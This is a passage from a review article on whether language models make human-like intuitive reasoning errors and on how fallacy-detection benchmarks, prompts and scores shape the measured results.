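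In one of the theory's standard problems, there are two premises:

- Either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.

About 60 percent of people say it follows that Mary has an ace. According to the theory, they first hold both possibilities in mind. Sally's king matches the king in the first possibility and nothing in the second, so they drop the second. That leaves only the first, in which Mary has an ace.

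The conclusion doesn't follow, because John may have a queen, another player a jack, and Sally a king. Then both premises are true and Mary need not have an ace. According to the theory, people can recover from the error by asking a question that brings the discarded possibility back, such as "What if John has the queen?"

Richardson and colleagues used software based on the theory to generate 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy. They put the problems into everyday language with invented settings, such as an alchemist studying strange substances, so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They asked 38 models what followed from each problem and told them that the answer might be nothing. A logic program checked whether each conclusion was valid, and the theory's software checked whether it was the predicted fallacy.

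The main measure was the share of a model's errors that matched the prediction:

fallacy rate = predicted fallacies / all logically wrong answers

A model that gets 200 problems wrong, 50 of them in the predicted way, has a fallacy rate of 25 percent. The researchers compared this rate with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. More capable models tended to have higher fallacy rates, with a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.360 and a p-value of 0.0265. The correlation is modest, since the models' capability ranking accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in their fallacy-rate ranking (ρ² = 0.13).

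Overall correctness had almost no correlation with the capability rating. The models got 40.6 percent right on average, ranging from 18.6 to 91.7 percent. The researchers also found no significant trend in predicted fallacies as a share of all answers. So the result is about the mix of errors rather than their number. One possible reason is that weaker models make more garbled errors, which match no theory, as the early GPT models did on Hagendorff's questions.

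Changing the order of the premises gives stronger evidence of a resemblance. Order doesn't affect what follows logically, but it affects how people reason. If people hear about Sally's king first, they have no list of possibilities to narrow down yet, so the theory predicts that they will keep both possibilities in mind. When the researchers reversed the premises, between 20 and 88 percent of each model's fallacies became correct answers, a statistically significant change for most models. Some answers might have changed on a second attempt even without the reversal.

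This is evidence of human-like fallacies but only indirect evidence for System 1, because the theory explains fallacies by how people narrow down possibilities, without needing two systems. The study also didn't switch reasoning on and off in the same model. The newest models it tested date from early 2025, and the trend may not continue in current models. The rise in intuitive errors that Hagendorff and colleagues saw in GPT-3 ended abruptly with ChatGPT.

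### Nudges with reasoning on and off

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) varied reasoning within each model. They studied nudges, small changes in how a website presents options that steer people without removing any choice. They tested 3,600 AI agents, programs that operate a web browser for a user, running on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Half had reasoning off and half had it set to high. Each agent visited a simulated grocery shop and chose between two products in each of six categories.

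Some agents found one product already selected. Dual-process theorists class this as a System 1 nudge, because accepting a default takes no thought. Others saw one product labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction, which the researchers class as a System 2 nudge because the shopper has to weigh the information. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so agents that ignored the nudge would choose the promoted product half the time.

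Agents kept the preselected product 92 percent of the time with reasoning off and 86 percent with high reasoning. For the customer satisfaction label, the figure rose from 96 to 98 percent. The researchers had predicted both changes from dual-process theory. To check the reasoning setting, they also gave the models a letter-counting task, on which high reasoning raised accuracy from 80.3 to 99.3 percent.

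Individual models differed widely from these averages. High reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of the preselected product from 84 to 48 percent, which is about chance, but most of the overall reduction came from the larger models. The rise for the customer satisfaction label came mainly from smaller models, such as GPT-5.4-mini, which went from 91 to 99 percent.

It is also unclear whether following the label is a mistake, since a careful shopper might well treat other customers' satisfaction as a reason to choose a product. The default result fits the System 1 explanation better, but even there, reasoning left most of the effect in place.

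### Repeating familiar puzzles

Models may also give human-like answers because those answers were in their training data. The bat-and-ball problem, its tempting answer and its solution appear all over the internet. In *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025) object that Hagendorff's 150 questions are three well-known puzzles with new numbers and objects. When they asked GPT-4o about the bat-and-ball problem, it gave the solution and explained how psychologists use the problem to study System 1. Hagendorff and colleagues also think ChatGPT's training data probably included similar questions.

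Researchers can test whether models' errors look like human intuitive errors by altering a famous puzzle so that its usual solution no longer applies. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered the riddles with reasoning off, and 100 people answered the same ones.

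The models got 84.9 percent of the real riddles right but only 50.7 percent of the altered ones. People got 50.5 percent of the real riddles right and 80.5 percent of the altered ones. When models got an altered riddle wrong, they had nearly always invented a trick. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually took the altered riddles literally.

The researchers also gave each model the first 40 percent of a real riddle and asked it to continue the riddle word for word. The more closely models could reproduce a riddle, the more likely they were to solve it, and the less likely they were to solve an altered version. This is hard to explain as human-like intuition, but it would be expected if the models were recalling a stored answer.

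An older study, *Decoding Stumpers* (Goldstein, Havin and colleagues, 2023), found another reversal when it gave 76 riddles to people and to four OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 solved 58 percent on average, and people solved 38 percent. But when asked to pick the right solution from two, most of the models did worse than chance, while people who had failed to solve a riddle still picked correctly 64 percent of the time.

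Reasoning models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made 97 well-known puzzles trivially easy. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 75.3 percent on the originals to 19.6 percent on the easy versions, while the accuracy of o3, a reasoning model, fell from 87.6 to 74.2 percent.

One of the puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour. If there are instead 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. The reasoning model o1 correctly answered yes to this easy version, but used the original's complicated argument. On 22 of the 97 easy puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the solution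 to the original puzzle.

To check whether the models couldn't solve easy problems, the researchers rewrote 64 of the problems with the same logic in a new setting, turning the chameleons into football fans, for example. Every model did better on the rewritten versions. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33 to 52 percent and o3's from 75 to 80 percent. Familiar wording therefore caused some of the errors, but GPT-4o still got almost half wrong without it.

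*Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reports similar failures on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones. For example, o3 scored 59.7 percent and GPT-4o scored 29.5 percent, but the gap between two different models may have other causes. Some variants are also badly worded. In one, three ants on a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question is how likely they are to collide. The intended answer is zero, but one model explicitly interpreted the phrase as meaning a random direction and answered 75 percent, which is correct under that interpretation.

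Comparing three versions of the same puzzle helps to separate the explanations. The table shows what each one predicts.

| Explanation | Original puzzle | Trick removed, wording nearly the same | Trick removed, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like intuition | Often the tempting wrong answer | Mostly right | Mostly right |
| Memorised solution | Mostly right | Often the original puzzle's answer | Mostly right |
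| Too little skill | Scattered errors | Scattered errors | Scattered errors |

The System 1 label would be less useful if it included memorised solutions, even though Kahneman counts well-practised recall as System 1. It would then cover errors that people don't usually make, and it would no longer predict which questions a model gets wrong. It would also be a poor guide to fixing the errors, because a model can write a long chain of thought that still follows the memorised solution, as o1 did.

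### What a resemblance says about the process

The same wrong answer can come from different processes. A person may answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball puzzle after a quick subtraction, while a model may do so because the phrase often follows the puzzle in its training data. Richardson and colleagues say their results don't imply that models and people share an internal process, and Halimeh and colleagues limit their comparison to behaviour. Hagendorff and colleagues argue that GPT-3's intuitive answers could only come from a System 1-like process, because the model had no way to deliberate internally. But that argument would also apply to the correct answers it gave directly.

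A resemblance can also depend on the prompt. Nighojkar and colleagues asked models to answer as people with different personalities, and used an algorithm to choose how much weight to give each one. The weighted mix of answers matched people's answers more closely than answers to a plain prompt did, even though the models were the same.

Resemblance to human errors is still useful for predicting a model's errors, whatever causes them. If a model makes the mistakes that tempt people, a human reviewer who reads its answers quickly is likely to miss them, so careful checking matters most on those questions. The premise-order result also suggests a simple check for yes-or-no questions about what follows from a set of premises. The user can reorder the premises and ask again, and if the answer changes, one of the two answers must be wrong.

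## Measuring whether a model can spot and name fallacies

A model's fallacy score depends on which fallacies the tester lists, which sound arguments the test includes, and how the tester words the question and scores the answers. A poor choice in any of these can produce errors unrelated to fast thinking.

### The list of fallacies

Researchers have no standard list of fallacies. The FALLACIES set that Wang and colleagues used has 232 types and one example of each, so it tests a model only once on each type. Other datasets have fewer types and more examples. LOGIC, which Jin, Lalwani and colleagues released in 2022, has 13 types, and its short examples come mostly from student quizzes. In one, a speaker claims to be a great leader for making great leadership decisions, and argues that the decisions are great because a great leader made them.

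In *COCOLOFA*, Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) recruited 143 crowd workers to write comments on 648 news articles with a language model's help. The resulting dataset, CoCoLoFa, has 7,706 comments, each labelled with one of eight fallacies or "none". Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) built MAFALDA by merging earlier datasets under one list of fallacies. They also labelled part of it by hand and wrote an explanation for each label.

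Fallacy types often overlap. Suppose someone writes, "All my neighbours say this natural remedy cured their colds, so it works." Three of CoCoLoFa's eight labels fit: appeal to majority, appeal to nature and hasty generalisation. If the dataset accepts only one, a model that picks either of the others is marked wrong for a defensible answer.

Some datasets let an item have several labels, including *Socrates or Smartypants* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2025). Two of the researchers labelled each item separately, then settled their differences by discussion. In one item, a joke, a doctor tells a couple they are going to have "a sun", and they ask how to harness its energy. It is labelled as both equivocation and false analogy.

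In *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025), two experts marked 20 types of fallacy in Italian social media posts, and could assign more than one type to the same words. They discussed their labels over several rounds to remove mistakes, but the dataset keeps their remaining disagreements because both readings may be reasonable.

### Sound arguments that look like fallacies

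FALLACIES and LOGIC contain no sound arguments, so they can test classification but not detection. Other tests include sound arguments that are easy to tell from the fallacies. Xu and colleagues took 502 fallacies from a Reddit forum for joke science questions, such as why meteors always land in craters, and used 502 ordinary sentences from web text as the sound items. A model could score well on such a test by distinguishing jokes from ordinary prose.

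Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, argue that most tests lack the sound arguments that matter most. They draw on the philosopher Douglas Walton's catalogue of more than sixty argumentation schemes, each with critical questions, or checks that an argument of that kind has to pass.

For an appeal to expert opinion, the critical questions are whether the person is a real expert and whether the subject is within their competence. The engineers who inspected the bridge pass this test, and the footballer fails it. For a generalisation from a sample, the question is whether the sample is large and representative enough. For an either-or argument, it is whether the options given are the only ones.

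Singh and colleagues call a sound argument "matched" to a fallacy if it uses the same scheme and passes the question that the fallacy fails. A test needs matched arguments to detect a model that objects to every mention of an authority, because that model would correctly flag the footballer's argument but would also wrongly flag the engineers' one.

To see how often existing tests include matched arguments, two annotators sorted 183 items labeled "none" from four datasets. Only 3 were matched arguments, one each from CoCoLoFa, MAFALDA and a Reddit dataset. The fourth dataset, Argotario, which comes from a game about fallacies, had no matched arguments. Of the other 180 items, 95 were arguments whose scheme corresponds to no fallacy on the list, and 85 were not arguments.

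The annotators agreed on 86.3 percent of the items. Kappa, a standard measure, corrects this figure for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators' kappa was 0.74, which implies that they would have agreed on about 47 percent of items by chance. They agreed much less on matched arguments, the category that matters here. When one annotator called an argument matched, the other did so only about half the time. But even if there had been twice as many matched arguments, they would have made up only 3 percent of the sample.

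### What happened when researchers supplied the missing arguments

Because matched arguments were rare, Singh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write them. For each fallacious comment, the model wrote two arguments on the same topic, with a similar style and length. The matched argument used the fallacy's scheme correctly, and the "wrong-scheme" argument used one of the other seven schemes.

In the bridge example, the matched argument would cite the engineers. A wrong-scheme argument might appeal to past practice: lorries of that weight have crossed the bridge every day for ten years without damaging it, so another can probably cross safely. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, removed arguments that did not follow the instructions for writing them, which left 655 matched and 738 wrong-scheme arguments for CoCoLoFa.

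The researchers then trained a small language model, ModernBERT, to sort CoCoLoFa comments into the eight fallacies and "none". This classifier wrongly flagged 16.6 percent of the benchmark's own sound arguments and 58.9 percent of the matched ones. It gave wrong-scheme arguments the label of the scheme they used 85.9 percent of the time and the label of the original fallacy 0.4 percent of the time. Both sets had the same topics and the same machine author, so the labels differed mostly because of the scheme.

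Two further checks gave similar results. The CoCoLoFa classifier also flagged matched arguments more often than ordinary ones on Reddit topics. It had been trained on news-article comments, which could have caused the gap, so the researchers trained another classifier on Reddit comments. The new classifier flagged 5.7 percent of the Reddit dataset's own sound arguments and 62.0 percent of the matched ones, so the gap grew from 27 to 56 percentage points.

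They also searched the original datasets for matched arguments written by people and found 13. The CoCoLoFa classifier flagged 7 of them, compared with 21 of 110 arguments that used none of the eight schemes. With only 13 items, the true flagging rate could be anywhere from about 29 to 77 percent.

Gemini might have written subtle fallacies by mistake, in which case the classifier would have been right to flag them. Three people who didn't know the classifier's answers judged 72 of the matched arguments, and by majority vote found 67 of them sound. The researchers had mixed in eight known fallacies as a check, and each judge caught six or seven. The classifier still flagged 30 of the 53 CoCoLoFa arguments that the judges found sound, or 57 percent. The wrong-scheme arguments were less reliable, since a separate panel found only 31 of 40 sound.

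Singh and colleagues conclude that the classifier has learned which scheme an argument uses but not whether the argument uses that scheme correctly. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the classifier did not flag 41 percent of the matched arguments, and a pure scheme detector would have flagged nearly all of them.

The two sets also differed in how they were generated and checked. Only the prompt for wrong-scheme arguments instructed Gemini to make the target type recognisable to a reader, and DeepSeek-V3 checked critical questions only for the matched set. These differences may help explain why the classifier flagged 93.5 percent of the wrong-scheme arguments, and they may also have raised the 85.9 percent figure.

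The researchers warn that the 58.9 percent figure depends partly on how Gemini wrote the arguments, so it doesn't predict how often a detector would raise false alarms in ordinary use. Their test set, released as Scheme Foils, covers only eight fallacy types and two sources of comments. The effect was weak for two of the types, appeal to nature and false dilemma.

### The wording of the question

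Singh and colleagues gave the same arguments to three general-purpose models: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.6-27B. They tested the models "zero-shot", with instructions but no examples or special training. In one prompt, they listed the eight fallacies and "none" and asked the model to choose a label. In another, they asked only whether the argument contained a logical fallacy, yes or no.

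The table shows the percentage of sound arguments that each model flagged when it had to choose a label. The last column shows how the gap changed under the yes/no question. A negative number means the model flagged matched arguments less often than the benchmark's own.

| Model | Benchmark's own sound arguments | Matched arguments | Gap under the yes/no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1 | 37.6 | −7.7 points |
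| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9 | 66.6 | −33.2 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5 | 33.0 | −25.6 points |

With the list of labels, both Claude models flagged matched arguments more often than the benchmark's own sound arguments, and Qwen flagged both at almost the same rate. With the yes/no question, all three models flagged the benchmark's own sound arguments more often. The results probably differ because few of those arguments fit any of the eight types, so a model that has to name a type tends to let them pass, while a model answering yes or no can object to any weakness. Casual online comments have plenty of weaknesses.

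The raw false alarm rates showed no consistent pattern, but all three models responded to the scheme. When they chose from the list, they gave the original fallacy's label to matched arguments more often than to wrong-scheme arguments, by 31 points for Sonnet 5, 46 for Haiku 4.5 and 26 for Qwen.

Smaller changes in wording matter too. In an earlier paper, Singh (2026) found that two Llama models scored between 90 and 94 percent on F1 (explained in the next part) when detecting fallacies with prompts tuned for the task, but much lower without that tuning. A tester should therefore fix the prompt before seeing any results.

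### The score

An average false alarm rate depends on the mix of sound arguments in the test. As an illustration, take the CoCoLoFa classifier's two rates and let s be the share of sound arguments that are matched:

false alarm rate = s × 58.9% + (1 − s) × 16.6%

If 3 percent of 1,000 sound arguments are matched, the classifier flags about 18 of those 30 and 161 of the other 970, or about 18 percent overall. If half are matched, the same classifier flags about 295 of the 500 matched arguments and 83 of the other 500, or about 38 percent overall. A test with few matched arguments is therefore weak evidence of how a detector would do on a debating site, where people often cite experts and precedents for good reason.

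F1 can hide false alarms as well. It combines the share of flagged items that really are fallacies with the share of fallacies that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

In the test by Xu and colleagues, nine models from 2024 and early 2025 missed almost no fallacies and had F1 scores of roughly 0.85 to 0.93. A model can score this high and still raise many false alarms. If it catches all 502 fallacies and has an F1 of 0.85, it must also have flagged about 177 of the 502 ordinary sentences, or 35 percent. Claude 3.7, for example, found a fallacy in the advice that a beginner should start with a flat board. A program that flagged every item would have an F1 of 0.67.

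Excluding invalid and unidentified cases also raises a score. Lim (2024) measured GPT-4's accuracy against a labelled dataset at 79 percent, or 90 percent with those cases excluded. The exclusion suited the planned use but makes the higher figure hard to compare with others. Both figures are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old.

Scoring gets harder when a model can give several labels. Xu and colleagues gave a correct label 1 point in first place, 1/2 in second, 1/3 in third and so on, and subtracted the same amount for a wrong label in that place. A model that gives only the correct label gets 1 point, while one that adds two wrong labels after it gets 1 − 1/2 − 1/3, or about 0.17. Grok-2 did unexpectedly well on this measure, largely because it gave few labels.

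Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ForEx*, ran into a similar problem with 107 statements about climate change, labeled with LOGIC's 13 types. Each model could give up to three labels per statement, and only about 20 percent of the models' labels matched the human ones. But about 72 percent of the statements had just one human label, so most of the extra labels were bound to count as wrong. GPT-5 matched about 53 human labels and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 54, but GPT-5 gave 290 labels and Claude gave 227, so their match rates were 18 and 24 percent.

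The researchers suggest that many of the mismatched labels reflect plausible readings that the human annotators left out. To test this, they translated the models' explanations into Lean, a program that checks proofs, and over 90 percent passed. This is weak evidence because Lean confirms only that the label follows from premises the model supplied. A model that supplies the rule that vague evidence plus a broad conclusion makes a faulty generalisation can "prove" that label for almost any vague remark.

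### Fast thinking or a learned shortcut

Recognising a pattern without checking how it is used resembles human intuition. *Think Twice* describes people committing a fallacy when they answer an easy question in place of a hard one. A model seems to do the same when it checks whether an argument cites an authority instead of whether that authority knows the subject.

For the trained classifier, though, the benchmark explains the shortcut. Nearly every CoCoLoFa comment that uses one of the eight schemes is a fallacy, so learning to check whether a scheme was used well would have barely helped the classifier during training. It also has no deliberate mode to switch on, since it returns a label without writing any text. Better training data is the more natural remedy, and Singh found that adding pairs of similar arguments, one sound and one fallacious, reduced false alarms.

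The three general-purpose models are a better test of the explanation because nobody trained them specifically on CoCoLoFa. They answered with reasoning off and a limit of 64 tokens, and they showed the pattern the fast-thinking claim predicts. But Singh and colleagues didn't run them with reasoning on, so the study can't show whether deliberation would close the gap. Claude Sonnet 5 relied less on the scheme than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did, which suggests a more capable model can do some of the checking even with reasoning off.

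Scheme Foils would suit a test of this. A researcher could run one model with and without reasoning on the matched arguments and on the fallacies they came from. The test needs the fallacies because a model can reduce its false alarms simply by flagging less. Missing knowledge should matter less than usual, since Gemini was told to state the expert's credentials in the argument itself for appeals to authority. If reasoning reduced false alarms without making the model miss more fallacies, that would be good evidence that the models had been skipping a check they could do.

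### The Touché 2026 contest

A 2026 contest comes close to a test of this kind. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026) describes tasks in which systems had to detect fallacies, classify them, or identify the scheme of a sound argument. The organisers chose sound arguments whose reasoning resembled one of eight fallacies. The contest's comments came from the dataset in *Breaking Down the Invisible Wall of Informal Fallacies in Online Discussions*. Sahai, Balalau and Horincar built that dataset by finding Reddit comments that mentioned a fallacy by name, using those mentions as rough labels, and having crowd workers clean up the labels.

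Singh and colleagues ran their CoCoLoFa classifier on the contest's 473 sound arguments, and it flagged 26.2 percent as fallacious. It flagged 16.3 percent of the Reddit dataset's own sound arguments and 42.9 percent of the matched arguments on Reddit topics. Choosing arguments that resemble a fallacy therefore made the test harder, but not as hard as writing arguments to pass the exact question that a fallacy fails.

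Contestants could use two versions of the comments, but only the "base" version makes for a fair test. It rewrites a comment so that it makes sense on its own. The "enhanced" version makes the reasoning more explicit, and Touché had Claude Opus 4.6 write it with access to the correct labels. In the organisers' example, a commenter dismisses Honda after trouble with two cars. The enhanced version adds that two cars are all the proof anyone needs, which makes the hasty generalisation much easier to spot.

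In the official results of Touché (2026), the best detection system had an average F1 of 0.957 on the enhanced text and 0.807 on the base text. A simple program that only weighs which words occur scored 0.884 on the enhanced text, so the rewriting made many answers easy to spot from vocabulary alone.

On the base text, the best system wrongly flagged 17 percent of the sound arguments and missed 22 percent of the fallacies. The organisers' own language model baseline flagged 77 percent of the sound arguments. One team that entered both tasks had an F1 of 0.859 for naming the fallacy from eight types but 0.751 for deciding whether there was one, even though a random guess is far more likely to be right on the two-way question. That fits the argument that recognising a scheme is easier than judging its use. The top detection system did worse at naming, but 27 of its predictions in that task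 were missing or invalid.

The results provide little evidence about deliberation. The top run is named "llm-court-01", and the organisers built their own courtroom system, in which language models act as adversarial advocates, according to Touché's programme. The organisers' system scored 0.704, below the 0.737 of a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small classifier that writes no reasoning. The published scores imply a test set of only 233 arguments, so the top system's 0.807 has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The systems also used different models and training data, so their ranking doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning.

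## Testing whether step-by-step reasoning improves fallacy judgements

Wang and colleagues tested their System 1 explanation by giving models a checklist. If models misidentify fallacies because they settle on their first answer, working through the possibilities one at a time should help. The checklist helped Claude Sonnet 4 a lot, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with it than without it.

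### Four ways of asking the same question

Each model had to name the fallacy in the same 232 statements, one for each type, under four kinds of prompt:

- **Baseline.** The model got the descriptions of all 232 fallacies and picked one.
- **Hierarchy.** The model first said whether the fallacy was formal or informal, then chose a category such as "syllogism" or "ambiguity", then chose a fallacy from that category.
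- **Steps.** The model got a checklist of yes/no questions for each fallacy and had to return the first fallacy whose answers all matched. Language models wrote the checklists from the descriptions, and the researchers corrected them in three rounds.
- **Steps plus graph.** After finding a match, the model looked it up in a graph of fallacies that models often confuse, ran the checklists for the related ones, and chose the best fit.

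The checklist for the accent fallacy has four questions: whether there is an original statement, whether it emphasises something, whether someone reinterprets it by emphasising a different word or phrase, and whether that changes the meaning. If all four answers are yes, the case counts as a match.

The table shows the percentage of statements that each model got right.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
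|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.2 | 44.0 | 43.5 |
| Hierarchy | 25.9 | 25.9 | 24.6 |
| Steps | 55.2 | 36.6 | 39.2 |
| Steps plus graph | 62.9 | 47.8 | 52.2 |

The hierarchy did worst for all three models, partly because a wrong choice at one level carries over to the next. Most errors came at the second level. A model that files an undistributed-middle argument under "proposition", for example, then gets a list of fallacies that doesn't include the right one. The prompts let models go back and change an earlier choice, but the models rarely did. The scoring was also stricter, because an answer counted only if all three levels were right.

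Wang and colleagues think models stick to their first guess, and that each model guesses some fallacies more often than others. Claude tended to choose hasty generalisation, GPT-4o a form of personal attack, and Gemini appeal to emotion. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reasoning steps helped only Claude because its first guesses were more varied and it followed instructions better.

### Whether the checklist made models deliberate

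The steps prompt told models to run the checks silently and begin the reply with the name of the fallacy, followed by any explanation. A model without a hidden reasoning trace, such as GPT-4o, therefore had to answer directly. It had to choose the name in its first few tokens, although the checks would have taken about 900 yes/no answers if most fallacies have four questions.

The baseline prompt didn't forbid explanations, so GPT-4o could write some reasoning before its answer. It may have done worse with the steps prompt because that prompt prevented this. This would fit the System 1 explanation, but it would mean that the steps prompt produced faster thinking than the baseline did. Wang and colleagues don't state whether Claude and Gemini had their reasoning settings on, so we don't know how much those models deliberated.

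The near-identical result for o4-mini is modest evidence against the explanation. Unlike GPT-4o, o4-mini could run the silent checks in its reasoning trace, so if skipping those checks limited GPT-4o, o4-mini should have done clearly better on the steps prompt.

The graph prompt supplied a short list of likely alternatives, made the model compare them, and asked for complete reasoning without requiring the fallacy's name first. Any of these changes could have raised the scores. Claude also often needed several rounds of prompting before it followed the whole procedure.

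Wang and colleagues tried one version that forced a model to do the checks, by sending each question as a separate query. They report that accuracy on 27 statements rose from 54.70 to 66.67 percent. The second figure is 18 out of 27, but no whole number of correct answers gives the first, since 14 would be 51.85 percent and 15 would be 55.56. If the true starting point was one of those, the improvement was three or four statements. The run took two days because of query rate limits, so the researchers didn't extend it.

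### How much of the improvement is real

Converted from percentages to numbers of statements, Claude's correct judgements rose from 98 in the baseline to 146 with steps plus graph, Gemini's from 101 to 121, and GPT-4o's from 102 to 111.

Claude's gain of 48 statements is too large to be chance. For the other two models, whether the gain could be chance depends on how many individual answers changed, and the paper gives only totals. By McNemar's test, the paired test described earlier, Gemini's net gain of 20 would be statistically significant if no more than about 90 answers had changed. GPT-4o's net gain of 9 would be significant only if no more than 17 had changed, for example 13 improving and 4 getting worse. So few changes are unlikely, because GPT-4o's total of right answers fell by 17 when only the steps were added, then rose by 26 when the graph was added.

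The researchers also report a gain of 3.4 percentage points for both GPT-4o and o4-mini in the introduction, but the scores in the results table give GPT-4o a gain of 3.8 (47.8 − 44.0). They describe running o4-mini with only the steps and graph prompts, so it isn't clear what baseline its gain is measured from.

A more serious problem is that Wang and colleagues built the graph from the models' baseline errors on the same 232 statements they used in the final test. If a model labelled a contextomy as an accent fallacy in the baseline, they linked the two fallacies in the graph. When the model saw the same statement in the final test, it probably picked the accent fallacy again, and the graph then directed it to check contextomy, the right answer. The graph may help much less on new statements, where the confusions could be different. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the graph misses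 some confusions because the sample was small, but reusing the statements is a bigger concern because it may have raised their scores.

The steps alone, without the graph, raised Claude's right answers from 98 to 128. This is the paper's best evidence that a procedure helps, but it comes from one model, and the checklists may have helped by stating the definitions more clearly.

Some of the remaining errors have little to do with thinking speed. GPT-4o recognised a "false conversion" but called it "fallacy of conversion", which isn't on the list of labels. Claude's second choice was the correct label in 39 percent of its 86 errors with the graph. Since the list includes both "appeal to emotion" and "appeal to anger", some of those first choices were probably defensible.

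### Prompts that make a model analyse first

An older study, *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024), covered more data and more kinds of prompt, although its models are now several generations old. It tested seven models on seven datasets with between 5 and 23 fallacy types. In single-round prompts, the model named the fallacy straight away, with or without being given definitions of the types. In multi-round prompts, it did some preliminary work first, such as writing its own definitions, discussing whether the text was reasonable, separating the premises from the conclusion, or following an instruction to think step by step.

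The main score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each fallacy type, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. A multi-round prompt did better in 41 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset. The average gain was 1.6 points for GPT-4 and 7.5 for Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model.

These gains are somewhat inflated. For each model and dataset, Pan and colleagues compared the best of six multi-round prompts with the best of two single-round prompts, choosing both by their scores on the test itself. Even if all eight prompts were equally good, the highest of six scores would usually beat the highest of two.

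GPT-4 shows less benefit in accuracy, the percentage of right answers. The table gives both scores for its best prompt of each kind, chosen by macro-F1.

| Dataset | Macro-F1, single-round | Macro-F1, multi-round | Accuracy, single-round | Accuracy, multi-round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argotario | 78.9 | 79.9 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| Reddit comments | 79.1 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 81.7 |
| LOGIC | 50.4 | 50.5 | 59.8 | 58.8 |
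| MAFALDA | 48.7 | 52.9 | 63.5 | 58.5 |
| US presidential debates | 42.3 | 41.3 | 45.6 | 43.6 |
| News propaganda | 34.8 | 35.4 | 58.5 | 52.1 |
| COVID-19 news and posts | 20.5 | 25.2 | 34.6 | 33.1 |

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy fell on five of the seven datasets. On MAFALDA, its macro-F1 rose by 4 points, but it got about 10 more of the 200 texts wrong. Both can happen if the model improves on rare fallacies and gets worse on common ones, so whether reasoning appears to reduce errors depends on which score is used. Llama 3 8B gained on both measures, with higher accuracy on six of the seven datasets, so step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped the weaker model more.

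The kind of analysis also mattered. Pan and colleagues ranked seven prompting methods from first to seventh on each test and averaged the ranks. Thinking step by step averaged 4.33, only slightly better than a single prompt with definitions (4.65). Separating the premises from the conclusion and checking whether the conclusion follows came last, at 5.84, although it is the most careful logical procedure of the seven. The researchers think it made the models focus on whether the argument was valid rather than on which fallacy it was. In most of these tests every text is fallacious, so checking validity helps very little with choosing the label.

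On LOGIC, examples helped GPT-4 more than step-by-step analysis did. Its macro-F1 was 55.1 with two examples of each fallacy in the prompt, compared with 50.5 for the best multi-round prompt. But the examples did not help on news propaganda, and they did not help most of the smaller models.

Jeong, Jang and Park (2025) added extra material to the prompt, including counterarguments, explanations and the goal of the argument. According to Wang and colleagues, this reduced fallacious reasoning but required a lot of manual work for each statement. If people have to supply the counterargument, the improvement is little evidence of whether the model would have thought of it by reasoning longer.

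### Reasoning models and joke questions

Xu and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on their joke science questions from Reddit. They concluded that too much reasoning hurts detection but structured reasoning helps classification. Both conclusions rest mostly on comparisons between different models, and their own tables complicate the second.

In the detection test, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, which write no reasoning trace, had the highest F1 scores. The reasoning models tended to raise more false alarms because they applied very strict standards to harmless sentences. The prompt probably encouraged this by telling the model that it would receive "sentences with logical errors", although half the sentences were sound. A model that follows this prompt and reasons for longer has more opportunity to report a fault that isn't there. This error would resemble that of the overconfident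 investors in *Think Twice*, whose extra analysis starts from a bad rule.

For classification, the table shows how often each model's list of labels included the correct one, averaged over 11 fallacy types. The generated items are 220 sentences that Claude 3.7 wrote with extended thinking, its reasoning setting, by following formal rules for each fallacy. The last column is the total number of labels each model gave for the 502 Reddit questions.

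| Model | Reasoning | Correct label found, Reddit (%) | Correct label found, generated items (%) | Labels given, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 41 | 87 | 1,382 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 38 | 75 | 1,139 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 49 | 80 | 1,414 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 47 | 75 | 1,405 |
| Claude 3.7 | Off | 45 | 79 | 1,510 |
| Claude 3.7 | On | 52 | 79 | 1,836 |

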